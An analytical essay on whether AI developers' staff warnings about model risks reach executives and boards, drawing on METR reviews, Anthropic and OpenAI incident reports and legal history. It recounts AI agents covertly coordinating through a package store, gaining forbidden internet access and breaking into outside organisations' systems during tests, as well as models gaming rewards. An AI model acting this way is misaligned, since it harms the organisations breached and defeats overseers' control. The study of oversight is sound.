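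A company can influence information generation, or which research happens at all. Lawyers for American tobacco companies, for instance, selected "special projects" for the industry's joint research council, partly with lawsuits in mind. A company can also control visibility, or who sees the results. In 2004, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the chemical company DuPont of withholding evidence since 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

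Perceived credibility concerns how far people trust a result. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator against what the manufacturers had published. The regulator judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 others, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. The last type is refusing to acknowledge a risk, as when the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

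All four categories could apply to the hypothetical finding about a model that switches off its logging program. The research manager could decline to pay for tests on longer tasks, restrict access to the logs, or describe the six attempts as an artefact of the sandbox. Executives who had read everything could still avoid stating that the model undermines oversight. An honest manager might do the first three for good reasons, such as a limited budget or a real fault in the sandbox, so an auditor can use the categories to decide where to look but not to prove intent.

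The industrial parallels also mostly involve companies whose leaders knew a good deal and kept it from the public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how tobacco and asbestos companies concealed and obscured research on their products for decades, and argues that technology companies have similar incentives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that governments should require companies to be transparent about their internal risk assessments, because developers know the most about their models. The tobacco companies' internal information came out through litigation, after enormous harm to public health. An executive who expects litigation to expose internal information can respond by disclosing more or by limiting what the company learns and records about its risks.

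### Why the law can make ignorance attractive

American courts can add punitive damages when a company knew of a danger and disregarded it. Suppose a product has a one-in-ten chance of containing a defect that is certain to cause harm. The company will pay $50 million if it didn't know about the defect and $200 million if it knew and sold the product anyway. Fixing the defect costs $60 million. A company that never tests for it expects to pay

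0.1 × 50 = $5 million.

A company that tests will fix any defect it finds, because $60 million is less than $200 million. It therefore expects to pay

0.1 × 60 = $6 million,

plus the cost of the test. Ignorance is cheaper even if the test is free, and even if the defect would do $300 million of damage to customers. The extra penalty for knowing gives the company a reason to fix what it finds and a reason to find nothing. If it had to pay $100 million for harm from a defect it didn't know about, never testing would cost $10 million on average, and it would test.

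The law limits how far leaders can protect themselves by arranging not to know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That covers a manager who cancels a test because he expects a bad result, provided somebody can prove his reason, but not one who never thought of the test. Directors also have a duty to set up some way of hearing about the main risks to their company. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed Boeing's shareholders to sue its directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, noting that no board committee had direct responsibility for it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

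Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of possible reforms reflect the same problem. Mandatory experiments would remove the option of not looking, and changes to liability rules could make ignorance less profitable. Ezell and Bucknall also list limits on confidentiality and wider legal privileges, which work against each other. The limits would let outsiders see what a company has found. A privilege that keeps safety analyses out of court would encourage staff to write frankly, which GM's staff had learned not to do, but companies could also use it to hide the results.

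### Lawyers and research at technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the influence of large technology companies on universities with that of the tobacco industry, cites a Reuters report that Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. The instruction concerned what researchers published, so it is evidence that Google tried to control its image, but it provides little evidence of what Google's executives heard.

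In September 2025, the Washington Post reported that current and former employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had given Congress internal documents about its virtual reality research. They alleged that Meta's lawyers began screening studies of sensitive subjects, including harm to children, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021. According to the documents, the lawyers suggested that researchers could protect their work by conducting it under attorney-client privilege, or could describe findings vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Two researchers said that after a teenager in Germany described adults propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality, a manager ordered the recording deleted.

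Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. That number is good evidence against a general ban on such research, but not against the allegation that lawyers changed how researchers worded their findings, which could have happened in any of those studies.

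In a 2020 Meta experiment, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta stopped the project and later said its method was flawed, since participants who already believed Facebook was harmful might feel better simply because they had stopped using it. That objection is reasonable, because participants knew whether they had given up Facebook. But according to the filings, some of Meta's researchers told Nick Clegg, then its head of global public policy, that the result was valid. If the filings are accurate, both the finding and the case for believing it had reached a senior executive, and Meta could have answered the objection by running a better experiment.

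## The developers' case that their own channels work

The fourth explanation, the developers' own, is that serious findings usually do reach people who can act on them. Contrasts like the one between GM and Anthropic favour this explanation. GM told its staff to avoid the word "defect", while Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment of how the company's own AI models might contribute to a catastrophe, and lists ways it could be wrong.

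Some of the people who assess the risks are senior. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders, so a warning has fewer layers of management in which to get lost. Staff can also talk to outsiders. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, wanted to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed, the company asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. Safety frameworks also require staff to write findings down, whereas the risk officer at Wells Fargo preferred to report on the state of the problem orally.

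Developers' leaders have also acted on bad news when doing so was costly, which is better evidence than their statements about their culture. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists safety decisions that were expensive for the company. They include strict biological safeguards, which he attributes partly to worrying results in trials of how much the models could help people with dangerous biology. In that case, a finding evidently reached Anthropic's leaders and changed what the company did. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

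As chief executive, Amodei could list only warnings that reached him. Inquiries have the opposite bias, because they examine only warnings that were followed by disaster. Risk reports, in which a developer argues in writing how dangerous its current models are, allow a fairer test, because METR has read internal versions of Anthropic's reports and published its opinion of them.

### The 2025 pilot

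Anthropic had committed to writing a full case about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) once its models passed a certain level of capability. In 2025 it practised on models it had already released. Four employees wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Two others, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote a separate internal review, and METR wrote an external one. The report covers nine routes by which a model acting on its own could set up a later catastrophe, from planting hidden flaws in code to distorting decisions inside governments. The four employees concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Both sets of reviewers agreed with that assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments for it.

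According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had more information than the public did. It received the unredacted risk report, a draft of the internal review and written answers to its questions. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of no other information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities.

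That item addresses the problem in Dye's model, where a reporter can safely withhold a bad result because the listener doesn't know she has one. Once she has confirmed in writing that no such result exists, withholding it becomes a lie, and most people find it harder to lie than to leave something out. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers too, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

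The checklist exposed one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to its trainers. Questions from METR, an outside organization, prompted Anthropic to investigate. It found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone had tried to mislead it. The people answering seem not to have known what had happened in training, which fits the second explanation, honest loss.

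METR's other check was weaker. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. If one in five employees had known something that contradicted the answers, interviewing one employee at random would have missed it 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would have missed it about 11% of the time. Volunteers are also not a random sample, although METR could approach other staff too.

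The document changed during review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. METR still wanted the authors to make clearer which evidence their conclusion depended on and explain how they judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Bowman and colleagues write that the exercise led Anthropic to revise its account of the dangers substantially and to change how it trained models. The exercise came too late to affect the release of the models it covered.

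### Right conclusions, thin support

The next reviews concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR (2026), which finished its review in March, received five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis, and said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

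When Anthropic's leaders approved the release, they did not yet have those weeks of experience and had only the weaker case. Later events supported their decision.

They also lacked any information about an incident in January 2026, when an early version of the same model, Opus 4.6, gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not identify the incident until August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three similar cases, but that search omitted a set that staff came across only while assembling material for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No report written in February could have mentioned the incident, however open the company's discussions were.

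METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that a model could automate research and development in some field, including AI itself. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

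Many of the problems were in a staff survey about what the model could do. METR criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company surveys ten researchers. Nine say a model could not do their job, and the tenth leaves the question blank. If a quarter of all the company's researchers thought the model could do it, the chance that nine random respondents would all say no is about 8%, and for ten it is about 6%. Counting the blank as a no makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, which is modest either way. But the result would then appear unanimous, and an executive reading a summary could not tell that one person hadn't answered.

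Anthropic expected to correct the public report in response. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. The company also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk estimate upwards as a result. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes further lapses that the company reported, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures are evidence against a culture of concealment, but the eleven-month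 gap weakens the claim that the channels work, because staff cannot report a problem that nobody has noticed.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the new estimate in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this more on the limits of the models' capabilities than on the company's safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". As models become more capable, the main reason for thinking them safe weakens, and the case for low risk has to depend more on safeguards and alignment training.

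### Which version leaders read

In all these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but found fault with the reasoning. For upward reporting, it matters whether the leaders who relied on that reasoning knew about the faults.

In some cases the internal document revealed more than the public one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to judge its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone at Anthropic who read the internal report could have seen those examples. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap in the section on automated research. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though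 it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

The public wording was a defensible summary of the private one, but it left out the doubt. That omission came after the information had gone up, when it left the company, so on this point the evidence favours the developers. A chief executive who read the private report learned that the answer was "about two, possibly more". The doubt mattered, because METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

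The errors that METR corrected are evidence against the developers' case. The miscounted survey answer passed Anthropic's own approval process and appeared in an official report, so leaders who relied on that report had the same wrong impression as the public, unless they had also seen the survey. The same is probably true of the "negligible" answer in 2025, since the staff who dealt with METR believed it themselves.

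None of this shows what the first drafts contained, or how they changed before METR saw them. A team lead could have deleted a worrying result in July, and METR would have reviewed a draft without it in August. METR's reviews and Anthropic's accounts describe the documents reviewers read, not the briefings the chief executive and directors received before making a decision. The public record may therefore not settle whether leaders saw the same gaps as METR, or whether a review ever changed a decision rather than just a document. More published details would help, such as the dates each draft reached the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, and the reviewers' comments attached to it.

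### The terms of outside review

How far METR's agreement supports the developers also depends on what METR could see and publish, and this has varied a good deal.

| METR's work | What METR saw | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one employee interview | Check the text under a confidentiality agreement; Anthropic changed nothing |
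| Four-company assessment, February to March 2026 | The most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and other non-public information | Withhold its own non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto or redact; Anthropic did neither, though METR made minor changes after its comments |
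| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private risk report, test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, staff interviews, but not the unreleased models | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the only one of these assessments that allows any comparison between developers. All four companies gave METR the same basic kinds of access. Anthropic also let METR test its defences from inside, which a member of its staff had arranged separately. METR concluded that AI agents within these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

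The four companies could not veto publication of METR's report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged compromises. Any company could drop out without METR disclosing it. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so its report can't show which company's internal reporting works best.

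Because companies could leave without an announcement, outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, saw a draft it disliked and left. If METR had announced every withdrawal, readers could have treated one as bad news, much as the decision-maker in Grossman's and Milgrom's theory treats silence.

METR also depends on the companies for its next round of access, which gives it a bias of its own. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism of METR's formal position seems right. METR's reviews of May and October are some evidence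 that it is not too friendly, since an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published them, but they don't show what a less dependent evaluator would have written.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, with the stated aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

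Deeper access for evaluators doesn't let the public check their conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely but not most of the evidence that had persuaded them. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was there to assess, but withholding the details also benefits Anthropic commercially.

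In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. If investigators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which investigators are too lenient. Her proposal would let the public verify more of what evaluators say, at least where companies allow it.

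*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to addressing what leaders were told. It proposes that outside auditors with secure access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims at one of four "AI Assurance Levels", with more confidence at each level. The lowest would be the baseline for all frontier AI, and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave.

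An auditor with that remit could follow a finding through the company. In the invented case of the model that switched off its logging program, she could compare the logs with the team lead's one-line summary, the manager's note that the problem was fixed, and the page the chief executive read. METR's reviews of Anthropic started from a report that employees had already drafted. The auditor's method would work only if the company had kept each version. Staff who expect an auditor to read their notes may also write fewer of them, as some GM employees did when they thought the company's lawyers would prefer it.

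## Did staff warnings reach executives? OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

METR's reviews reveal little about what happens between someone first noticing a problem and an executive first hearing of it. The fullest public record of that stage concerns OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026, on which OpenAI published a technical report in August. Most of the report covers what the AI agents did, but a few passages describe what staff noticed.

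### What staff noticed, and when

Some of the agents were in training, and others were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. On 12 May, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages.

| Date, 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
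| About 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not public |
| 27 June | On-call staff, after a security alert | Agents in an ExploitGym run using the board and moving around the internal network | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after an outage | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | Took it offline, then rebuilt it with tighter controls |
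| 19 July | Responders, after another alert | Unusual use of credentials, linked to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | The same investigation | Signs that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first team had seen the board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

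The on-call staff of 27 June traced the alert to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package store as a message board. The alarm was accurate, but they decided the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, and the word "advised" leaves unclear who received the advice and whether that person told anyone more senior. Eight days later, according to the company, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders had apparently never heard what their own on-call staff had found.

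Two groups had now seen the message board. If each had an independent 80% chance of getting the news to those leaders, both would have failed only 4% of the time. Either the chance was much lower or the two failures had a common cause. That cause may have been that the responders of 5 July, who found a compromised server, handled it as a security incident. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was a competent response to a security incident, but it did not explain why agents with unrelated tasks were helping one another or establish whether they would do so again once the tests resumed. The rebuild also cleared the message board, although staff kept a copy of the old storage.

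This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. The company writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, says they "should have", and adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI thus admits a failure in the summary but only a possibility in the technical report, so a reader who saw just one account could judge the company's internal reporting differently from a reader who saw the other.

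Outside investigators did not settle the matter. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Those dates exclude everything staff saw in May and June, as well as the decision of 27 June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that period. That account includes admissions that a company trying to hide the affair would have left out, and TNW pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed the breakout itself when it had easier options.

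### New rules for escalation

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment to its incident response plan. The protocol will list the behaviours that staff must escalate and set a response for each level of severity. It will cover what employees notice as well as what automated monitors flag. It will specify which teams must take part, and who has the right to pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

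Each part corresponds to a point where the warning stalled. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the planned triggers, so a team that saw the message board today should have to escalate it even if its members thought it was just a curiosity. The on-call staff of 27 June apparently asked whether the activity was bad enough to stop the run. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule makes pausing the default for its most severe alerts, so under that rule they would have had to stop the run, because the alarm was genuine. Someone with defined authority to approve the 7 July restart would have been the natural person to ask what else had gone wrong in earlier runs.

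Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI described it in August. It also relies heavily on the judgment of whoever grades the severity. The June responders could have rated the same alert as minor, and the 30-minute rule would then not have applied. OpenAI's example triggers closely resemble the incident it had just been through, and the next one may not match them. The published outline also does not state how severe an event must be before the chief executive or the board is told. In its account of the incident, OpenAI mentions executives only after the company had understood the scale of the problem, when teams began reporting to them regularly.

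### Anthropic found its incidents by searching

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for up to three months before anyone looked for it.

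OpenAI's staff saw something that did not reach executives, but at Anthropic, by the company's own account, nobody had a warning to pass on. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environments, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. If an executive had asked in June whether any model had escaped from a test, staff could honestly have said no.

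Anthropic's checks were likely to miss the three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). A random sample of one run in a hundred would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of one in ten would have had about a 47% chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed. Even the full search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6.

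A developer can detect an incident and still describe it incorrectly. In July, Anthropic judged the three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had said it believed the systems were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way that favoured carrying on. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose quickly. An executive who had read only the July version could reasonably have decided that sealing the tests better would fix most of the problem. The July version had placed the incidents in a milder category, but there is no sign of bad faith, and Anthropic corrected it publicly.

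On other occasions Anthropic's staff did notice problems, and the company acted. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing it learn to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Anthropic lost training time through both decisions, so they count in favour of the developers' claim that their channels work. But according to the same account, new tasks were arriving faster than people could vet them. In some cases human reviewers dismissed accurate automated flags as false alarms, and faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Much like OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, these reviewers had a correct alarm and the authority to discount it. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

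The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, a reprinted Washington Post article, reports a similar escape at Meta. A model told to attack a fictitious company broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly left internet access open, and Anthropic's three cases involved the same misconfiguration. Irregular said it had resolved the issues. The two competitors were therefore running tests with the same hidden fault, and either could have warned the other if it had found the fault early. As reported, Meta explained how the model got out, but not who noticed or whom they told.

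### Pressure to ship

OpenAI's account of separate teams and unclear categories leaves out a warning that reached top executives. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed them months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed. The newspaper had seen the messages, so this is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, though a few emails do not show everything the executives knew or did.

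The employees who wrote the emails warned of a general weakness, and the team that made the sighting on 26 May had seen one result of it. Executives received the emails but put the schedule first, while the May warning stalled below them. The two warnings are connected, because OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. If it is even roughly right, though, executives who turned down the general warning made it less likely that they would hear the specific one in time.

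It is also unclear how high the emails went. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article, adds that, according to employees, president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make most day-to-day security decisions, and chief executive Sam Altman is not deeply involved. A warning could have reached "top executives" without reaching Altman, although he makes the final decisions on risk. The summary also lists Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that have disclosed escapes by their models. It does not list xAI, which could mean that xAI had no such incident, didn't find one or didn't publish it.

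OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has dedicated channels for raising concerns, and has slowed some of its AI development. The slowdown counts in the company's favor, but the channels are less relevant here because the two employees had no trouble finding someone to tell.

Staff who spoke to Wired for *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI* (August 2026) also blamed pressure to ship. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Washington Post that both OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well. She left OpenAI's board in 2023 after supporting an attempt to remove Altman, so she is not a neutral observer of the company.

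After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. This is some evidence against the view that its leaders always put the schedule first. But by then the intrusion was public and state attorneys general were writing letters, so the pause is equally consistent with leaders who act once they understand a danger and leaders who wait until everyone else understands it.

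Complaints continued into the autumn. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Employees at several frontier developers told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These accusations point to different explanations. Executives who are out of touch lack information or have stopped absorbing it, and might decide differently with a better report, whereas those who prefer profit already have that information.

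There is public evidence against the first accusation, at least in its broad form. Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written at length about pacing frontier AI development. But a chief executive can sincerely worry about AI in general without knowing about a message board in one test environment. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work, and that it might hold back again even at a cost. Because the employees are anonymous and Mills does not say how many made each complaint, the article can't show how common these views are.

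A dispute over three dismissals has made staff accounts harder to interpret. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on handling information and did not connect the firings with METR or the incident. OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing them for being outspoken, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published the evidence it acted on, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. What the remaining staff believe may affect upward reporting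 as much as the truth does. The three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, employees will make fewer reports than they should under OpenAI's new protocol, which relies partly on them reporting what they notice.

On the public evidence, honest loss best explains what happened to the May sighting, and pressure best explains the reply to the emails. Either could explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. They might have thought the behaviour was more of the familiar cheating in tests, or they might have wanted to avoid delaying a release.

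### Records that would settle it

The two explanations would leave different records. If news of the May sighting was lost unintentionally, the team's messages should show people discussing an odd piece of model behaviour among themselves, with no instruction to keep it quiet. The ticket for the 27 June alert should record a severity grade, a reason for letting the run continue and the names of those who read it. If the reason includes a deadline, pressure becomes the better explanation. The same is true if a deadline appears in any record of the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. That record would also show whether the person who approved the restart had seen the June ticket.

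Briefings to Altman, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee between 26 May and 19 July would show how far up each warning went. The two employees' emails, with their dates, recipients and complete replies, would also show this.

A single ticket can mislead, so an investigator would also want the other alerts the on-call staff handled in those months. If they had let 200 runs continue after similar alerts and 199 had turned out harmless, the decision of 27 June would look like an ordinary error under a lax rule. If they had normally stopped such runs, somebody would need to explain why they let this one continue. At Anthropic, the useful record is the list of transcripts that reviewers sampled before July. If one of the six runs was on it, then a person or a monitor had the evidence and passed over it, and the company would need to revise its account that nobody noticed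 the incident.

Some of these documents probably survive. In August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the incidents, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, so METR could ask employees who had read which transcripts before July.

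## Did executives tell the board? OpenAI from 2022 to 2025

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its directors heard about the Hugging Face incident, or when. An earlier dispute over what the board was told is better documented because it became part of a court case. On 17 November 2023, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 750 employees threatened to quit, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

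Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, later sued Altman and the company for abandoning their charitable mission. Former executives and directors gave sworn depositions in 2025, and jurors heard from many of them at the trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board. The testimony is still better evidence than the earlier anonymous accounts, though Musk's lawyers used much of it to attack Altman's honesty.

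### Five things the directors found out for themselves

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said that he gave directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes", and that this left them unable to judge how well those processes worked (Fortune, 2024).

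One of those processes was review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that was meant to examine models before release. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified in a deposition that three matters involving the safety board contributed to the dismissal. Altman had said that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without its review. He had also said that OpenAI's lawyers considered a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, exempt from review. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces the exchange. McCauley mostly answers "yes" to a lawyer's descriptions, so her testimony confirms what troubled her but adds little detail.

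| What directors learned | How they learned it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had launched ChatGPT | Toner saw screenshots on Twitter | Toner's testimony |
| The test in India lacked approval | An employee stopped a director in a hallway after a board meeting | Press report |
| The safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements | Toner asked for proof | Press report |
| Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund | Director Adam D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner, then emailed the board | Toner's testimony |
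| Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review | Screenshots supplied by a senior executive | McCauley's and Sutskever's testimony |

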